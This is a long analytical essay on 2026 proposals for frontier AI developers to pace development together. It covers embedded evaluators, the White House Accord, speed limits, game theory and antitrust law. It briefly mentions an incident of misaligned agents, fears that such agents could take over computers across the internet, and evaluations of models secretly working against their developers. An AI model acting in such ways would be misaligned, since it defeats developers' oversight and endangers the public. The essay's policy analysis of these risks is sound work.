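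A company's conduct could also help show whether it is acting only from self-interest. A self-interested company would be expected to pause for less time when a rival is close behind than when it has a comfortable lead, and to resume once its own systems are repaired, even if the same danger remains at its competitors. It would be hard to explain by self-interest why a company gave rivals a costly safety method during a pause, without publicity and before any regulator asked. OpenAI's disclosure in October of a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, is much weaker evidence of a broader motive, because OpenAI gave up little by disclosing the flaw and used the affected software itself.

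## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were each pausing on their own, people at both companies were asking for a way to slow down together. Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when it published research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. It wanted developers to have the option of a coordinated, verifiable pause. OpenAI answered that governments must decide. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the company's view is that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should set the pace of progress.

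Neither position changed any developer's best response. An option to pause has no effect until somebody builds it, and a company that leaves the decision to governments can keep racing until they act.

### The employees' letter

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to a government because, they wrote, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

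That describes players who cannot reach a joint optimum by best response. It fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and the remedy depends on which game it is. Verification tools could be enough in a stag hunt, but a single-round prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties.

| Company | Signatories on the first evening | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
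| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the only major developer missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Gold and Sugden's argument for team reasoning requires the members of a group to have common knowledge that they share an aim. A public letter signed by senior people at rival companies is one of the few ways to create that knowledge. An Anthropic researcher who worried privately about the pace now knows that hundreds of people at OpenAI worry too, and they know that she knows. But most of the signatories cannot decide how fast their employers work, and the letter does not commit those who can to do anything.

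Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the wording too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could refer either to models that escape from tests or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, and right, because it let people with different fears sign the same text. But the ambiguity also postpones a disagreement, since people who agree that the world needs a way to slow AI development may disagree about when to use it.

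### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

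He thought every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. A team reasoner would treat a rival's accident that way, and so would a developer in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. A self-interested developer would do so only to the extent that its own systems might have the same fault.

By pacing, Amodei does not mean stopping. Companies would continue to train models but would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

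1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

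Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. Embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they can shorten the detection lag. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is moderate, pacing lasts only if this lag stays below a limit. How much evaluators shorten it depends on how soon rivals learn what they find. Suppose an evaluator needs two weeks to notice a breach and publishes a report every three months. Rivals would then learn of the breach about two months after it began on average, and three and a half months after at worst. If the evaluator could announce the breach immediately, rivals would learn of it after two weeks.

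Only the second step would let developers make their promises depend on one another. Two equally advanced companies that both had Anthropic's policy could still continue without adequate safeguards, and a common limit would prevent this. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The main legal obstacle is competition law.

The third step would bring outsiders into the group. Its first result is a modest one, a hotline that the United States has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline spreads warnings faster, but there is no limit yet for either country to follow, and a hotline would not show whether they were following one.

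### What an endorsement is worth

Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He pledged that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also responded favourably, but ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model.

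A chief executive gives up almost nothing by publicly endorsing pacing, and even one who intends to race has a reason to do so. In the stag hunt with risks of 50% and 60%, Careful is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Suppose a developer puts that likelihood at 45%, and thinks a careful rival would certainly endorse pacing and a racing one would do so 90% of the time. After an endorsement, its estimate rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9), or about 48%, which is still below 50%, so it races.

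Acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence. If 60% of careful rivals would give inspectors full access, but only 15% of racing ones would, a rival that gives full access is about 77% likely to be careful.

An endorsement can still tip a stag hunt toward cooperation when the players already come close to trusting each other. A developer that starts at 49% instead of 45% ends at about 52% after the same endorsement, which is enough. In a stag hunt, a company also has a reason to keep its word if its rivals believe it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking it. A public statement reaches every rival at once, so each can see that the others have heard it.

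By the same reasoning, refusing a popular endorsement that requires no sacrifice should be stronger evidence than giving it. Zuckerberg's case shows the limits of that inference, because someone who says his company will look after its own models may be careful but not want a joint plan.

Altman's pledge about evaluators was worth more than his agreement with Amodei, because outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had kept it.

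### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all this. The companies will also meet to set standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

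Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a joint slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step". His praise is consistent with that view because the accord requires nobody to slow down. Three days earlier, Trump had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, so a company that broke it would suffer only damage to its reputation. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it, which creates the dangers of evaluator shopping described earlier. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the signatories did not promise to share the findings with one another. The accord does little to shorten the detection lag unless auditors are free to publish.

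The regular meetings could matter more, because developers can use them to agree on what counts as keeping a promise. Developers need that agreement before they can make their promises conditional on one another.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

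The arrangement with METR, the research organisation that had analysed the Hugging Face incident, comes much closer to Amodei's promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October the six received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

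METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and restrictions on using what employees tell them |
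| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious investigations by capable organisations, and they may well make OpenAI's models safer. But the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to some of its staff. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Rivals that had agreed to pace development would need that check, because a company could pass all four assessments while breaking the agreement.

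The publication rules could also hide a breach. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which protects readers from false reassurance but doesn't tell them what the employee said.

Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had worked closely on METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident, see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfill the White House Accord. Since the accord requires only some independent evaluator, a company that had promised more could cite the common standard to justify doing less. Later phases will show whether OpenAI has done this. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a second assessment, with broader access, in early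 2027.

Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 Anthropic staff in July, more than 900 for each of the six METR researchers. Six people might still notice a large training run that broke an agreement, because such a run takes weeks and involves many employees. They would find it harder to tell whether hundreds of researchers were quietly using a new model to speed up their work.

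METR's first findings show both the use and the limits of such access. By the end of November, it had reported that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had almost doubled over the past year, mainly because the company was using its own AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic held back much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Rivals would want to know a rival's rate of progress before agreeing to slow down, but they can't check METR's figure.

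### The case for a law

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed five principles for frontier developers:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and not only when they release it. They disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
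- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to help build future ones, except probably for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safety and security.

In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) observes that the power to block training nearly amounts to requiring a licence to train. This power would also change developers' payoffs, which none of the earlier proposals did. A developer that knows it will have to stop if its safeguards fall behind gains much less by racing, and it no longer has to guess whether its rivals will hold back.

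In September, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because, unlike a fixed cap, they let a company go faster if it makes its models safer. Each developer then has a selfish reason to pay for safety research that it might otherwise leave to its rivals. But Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and developers will disagree about them for the same reasons they would disagree about Alaga and Schuett's.

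### How a speed limit would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model makes its research one and a half times as fast. The second model then takes four months, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.8. These intervals shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 18 months, however many there are. No real company could build endless models in 18 months, since experiments and data centres take time, but the sum shows why people fear a runaway. A waiting period forces the company to keep working with older models for a while:

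| Wait before a new model may speed up research | New models after 12 months | After 17 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 75 days | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The waiting period does not change the count in the first year, when research is still fairly slow. It matters most once a company could build a new model in less time than the period lasts. Lawmakers who held off until the effect was obvious would therefore have very little time to impose a waiting period.

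The restriction applies to a company's internal activity, so a developer could break it without releasing anything. Enforcing it would require inspectors who could see which models the research staff were using, which is more than OpenAI's assessors can see now.

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. Amodei says no incident prompted this. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to add more than 100 others. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse.

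Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic may have given up far more to signal restraint by delaying than it would have with an endorsement. Sceptics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Outsiders cannot tell whether they are right, but METR's researchers might be able to, since they could ask the engineers whether the run had been ready to start in November.

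Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. One would expect a company in a prisoner's dilemma to act this way, taking a small step alone while supporting a large one for everybody. The company may still be sincere, since a team reasoner of Sugden's kind would do the same while it lacked assurance about its rivals.

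Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and each would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold. OpenAI proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a geometric mean probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common scale.

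A common scale would help rivals see when one of them was close to an agreed limit. But a perplexity score depends on the text chosen and on how the model divides it into pieces, and a developer could lower its model's score by training on similar text. An independent party would have to choose the text and keep it secret.

The two plans differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency to be able to stop a training run. Parekh notes that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, although in June the company wanted governments to decide. Developers can all want a common limit and still fail to get one because each prefers its own version.

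### Would the leaders freeze their lead?

Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting to slow everyone down because it is ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are made for companies with large legal departments, those companies get to write them and keep new competitors out. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from Hot Air, adds that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷. The laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

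The criticism of the low threshold is fair, and it is hard to see why Anthropic needs the threshold to be so low. Its effect depends on what else the law requires. Anthropic's June framework for regulation would cover only developers that also had large revenues or research budgets, and a bill with that condition would exempt small companies.

The speed limit itself is more likely to shrink a leader's advantage than to preserve it. In the example above, suppose a follower is three months behind. After 17.5 months without any waiting period, the leader has built eight new models and the follower four. If both must wait 75 days, the leader has built four and the follower three. The leader is still three months ahead, but it has lost most of the advantage that comes from using better models to build better models. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as under Anthropic's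 own rule, the follower would catch up even faster.

Capability thresholds are more open to abuse. A company that already has strong safeguards could lobby for requirements that its rivals cannot meet, and a company with a model just below a threshold could lobby to keep the threshold where it is. Le Pogam complains that Amodei does not consider how to keep the regulators themselves honest.

### Penalties and self-interest

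Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, least of all the company that is winning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions the comparison with bank supervision. He argues that examiners inside a bank have an effect because the government can punish the bank severely, whereas METR has no such power over Anthropic. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which has since gone ahead.

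He is right about the September plan if the game is a prisoner's dilemma with few future rounds. An evaluator that can't impose penalties can still help in a stag hunt, or when rivals can punish a breach by racing, because the players in those cases need reliable information more than fines. But rivals would have to agree to slow down before they could punish anyone for breaking the agreement.

The November principles largely accept Karpf's point. Amodei now wants compliance to be compulsory, because one noncompliant company could endanger the public. He wants the government to be able to block training, wants liability for harm to continue, and says states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress.

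Anthropic's private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of what it wants than an essay. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, and a draft Anthropic bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws, according to TechCrunch as relayed by Diario TI. The company may have changed its mind between October and the end of November. If so, its lobbyists should now be asking for a federal law that leaves states free to make their own laws, and lawmakers will know whether they are.

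### Outsiders

China's government reacted coldly to the September essay. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Part of the reason is that Amodei combines his offer of cooperation with support for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so Beijing could see a proposal to slow down together as a plan to hold China back.

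Hot Air argues that pacing is impossible because Chinese developers will not take part. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index can overstate a model's ability, and Amodei still puts the US lead at up to 6 to 12 months. But if Chinese developers keep going at full speed, US developers lose a month of their lead for every month they delay, so even by his estimate the lead is too short for the "extra year or two" that he hopes to gain.

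If export controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their present speed, US developers could slow down by the same proportion without losing ground. After four years, US developers would have reached the level they would otherwise have reached after three. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat if those models appeared later. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei believes, and he doesn't consider fear of China a strong reason to reject a pause.

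China might also have its own reasons to slow down. Its official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, the danger that Amodei's speed limit addresses. But Chinese institutions, like American ones, also include people who are pursuing it. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a plan for achieving recursive self-improvement.

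### Is the plan too weak?

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. A developer can write a risk assessment that satisfies the law and reveals little. He complains that Anthropic itself produces one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks mandatory tests add little to what the major developers already do unless failing one has consequences. The power to block a model would create those consequences only if the regulator used it.

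Mowshowitz's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how safe careful development can be. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Someone who says yes regards the problem as a stag hunt and is only waiting for assurance that the others will stop, while someone who says no wants advanced AI enough to build it even if everyone else stopped.

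Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban and a slowdown would need much of the same enforcement system, including inspectors and a regulator that could stop a training run, so supporters of the two could cooperate for some time before their aims diverged.

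Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new session in January. Any bill would need either the signature of a president who has promised not to slow AI development or enough votes to override his veto. For now, developers that want to limit their pace together can do so only by agreeing among themselves.

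## Competition law as a limit on agreement

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can escape it by signing a binding agreement, but competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) exists largely to stop business rivals from doing that. If two sellers of the same product agree to produce less, the price rises and both earn more, although each could earn still more by secretly producing extra. Their payoffs have the same structure as those of two developers choosing between Careful and Fast. Customers pay more when the sellers keep their agreement, whereas the public may avoid a disaster when the developers keep theirs. Yet in both cases a court sees rivals agreeing to supply less than they would if they competed.

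### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US federal law from 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must prove that the companies agreed, but the agreement need not be signed. In a 1984 case involving Monsanto, the Supreme Court looked for evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

That test resembles the distinction between best-response and team reasoning. A company that pauses only because it expects its rivals to pause is making its own decision. If its executives have discussed with those rivals what "we, the developers" should do, and then do their part, they are close to a common scheme. Internal records of team reasoning could therefore also help a plaintiff.

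Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A coordinated pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it as illegal *per se*. The law firm Holland & Knight sees the same danger in pacing agreements, and doubts that any safety argument, however compelling, would save an agreement that a court had put in the *per se* category.

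Safety may not be a good defence under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public best. Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the scale of the possible harm seems a better argument for leniency.

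### Six forms of restraint

| Form of restraint | Do rivals agree with one another? | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A pause decided alone | No | Little |
| Parallel pauses after public statements | A court would have to infer it | Uncertain, and defending a lawsuit is expensive |
| Shared safety standards | Yes, about safety | Moderate, usually under the rule of reason |
| An agreed limit on speed | Yes, about output | High, and possibly illegal outright |
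| Pauses run by a common auditor | Each signs only with the auditor | Considerable, but less than for a direct agreement |
| A rule set by government | No | Little |

A developer that pauses alone has not made an agreement, so the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose in the summer of 2026 carried little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A conditional promise is more useful to rivals but carries more legal risk. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a stag hunt, this statement gives a rival a reason to be careful. It also reads like an offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it helps a plaintiff prove an agreement.

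Parallel conduct alone is lawful. Judge Richard Posner, quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, wrote in a 2015 case about text message prices that a company may raise its price in the hope that competitors will follow, as long as it hasn't communicated with them about it. The same reasoning should protect an AI developer that pauses in the hope that others will. Public statements weaken this protection because they are a form of communication, which is also why they create common knowledge among rivals.

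On shared standards, Holland & Knight says a court would view a promise to "jointly invest in safety research", with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps with the first promise, though Holland & Knight calls its protection "only partial". The Act requires courts to judge genuine joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in time risk paying only the actual losses they cause, instead of three times those losses. But it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research or the sale of products developed outside the venture. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably use the Act to build a common safety test, but not to promise each other slower training.

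A standard can also limit the pace of development. If developers agree not to train a model beyond a certain capability until it passes an alignment test, and no model can pass it yet, they have agreed to stop at that capability.

An agreement that explicitly limits speed is the most exposed to competition law, whether it restricts computing power, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for a breach, also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement contains all of these features.

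Their mutual auditor version is easier to defend because each developer signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another's work, so Felstead thinks the arrangement would function much like a direct agreement. In recent cases about pricing software, two federal appeals courts have asked whether the software pools competitors' private information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). If courts asked the same question about auditors, one that collected private results from every developer and told them all when to stop would be at greater legal risk than one that examined each company separately and published what it found.

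Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution because developers that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Informal approval from officials protects them much less. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore probably not protect companies that used its meetings to agree on a slower pace.

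### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their allegation that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

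The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* base their case on press reports and public statements. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they describe the agreement they allege as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the plaintiffs make of it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter about the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination was taking shape |
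| 12 September | Amodei's essay, including his request for an antitrust waiver | An offer, from someone who knew the legal risk |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond favourably | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI won't wait for an exemption | OpenAI went ahead despite the risk |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

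The plaintiffs claim that slower progress harms them by making their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to the "shortcut" of companies deciding together to slow down for safety, but not to each company deciding on its own. They also don't oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan adds that they don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

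The plaintiffs still have to show that these statements amount to an agreement. Amodei proposed common limits but wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and the public endorsements set no speed, threshold or date. The endorsements also required almost no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes actual work among three of the defendants, but companies can work together on safety without promising to develop more slowly.

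Harm could be even harder to prove. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the plaintiffs sued, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days after that. Subscribers would have to show that such models would have arrived sooner, or been better, without the alleged agreement.

If they succeeded, the damages would depend on how much the agreement had slowed development. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a three-month slowdown makes their subscriptions 5% less valuable. The subscribers lose $30 million, and triple damages come to $90 million. If a year-long slowdown made the subscriptions 25% less valuable, the subscribers would lose $600 million and could recover $1.8 billion. Developers would owe little if their agreement achieved nothing, but a long slowdown could ruin a small member.

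The case appears to be at an early stage. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described it on 8 November as a new lawsuit and mentioned no ruling.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between laboratories "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

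In his reply, Altman welcomed a federal framework but denied that OpenAI had to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane likewise said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today. The companies were reportedly also planning an industry standards body, and Altman told employees that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

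These positions may concern different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Developers can share a test method or a warning under existing law, as Altman and Lehane suggest. If they want to discuss how fast each should train models, Amodei has good reason to ask for protection first. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies.

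The industry has since asked for more than a narrow waiver. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

### How officials have responded

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce federal antitrust law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson fears regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

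The Justice Department has been more welcoming, but it has not favored an exemption. In April, before Amodei's request, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward was running the antitrust division, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he considered existing law sufficient for safety work and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the antitrust division under the previous administration, see no need for an exemption either.

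Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar statement about AI could cover warnings like the one Irregular passed to OpenAI about its faulty test environment. It would help less with a slowdown, because the 2014 statement concerned technical threats and defences, not output or business plans.

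Members of Congress have questioned whether an antitrust waiver for the AI industry would strengthen the largest companies, and some smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.

Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but favoured guidance. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to any test that weighed safety against competition, because the agencies lack the expertise to apply one and the engineers' case may forbid such a test. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.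 The two agencies are also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes.

An agency can issue guidance to tell companies what it will do, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. A court may find the guidance persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. An agency's waiver would therefore not have prevented the September lawsuit. Only Congress could rule out such suits completely.

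### The same conduct in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Mayer Brown reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing algorithms, recently said the Commission can pursue companies for a concerted practice or an exchange of information without showing a formal agreement. Public endorsements followed by parallel slowdowns could therefore be riskier in Europe than in the United States.

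EU law also offers a defence. Companies may restrict competition if this improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers might argue that a short pause makes their products safer. This defence would be harder to use if most of the benefit went to people who never bought those products.

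A case against German carmakers shows why regulators distrust joint decisions on technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the collusion.

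Competition authorities spare the first cartel member that confesses from punishment so that members will betray one another. In effect, they deliberately put the members in a prisoner's dilemma. A secret agreement among AI developers to slow down would be just as vulnerable, since a member that wanted to race again could report its partners and might escape punishment itself.

### What legal risk does to the incentives

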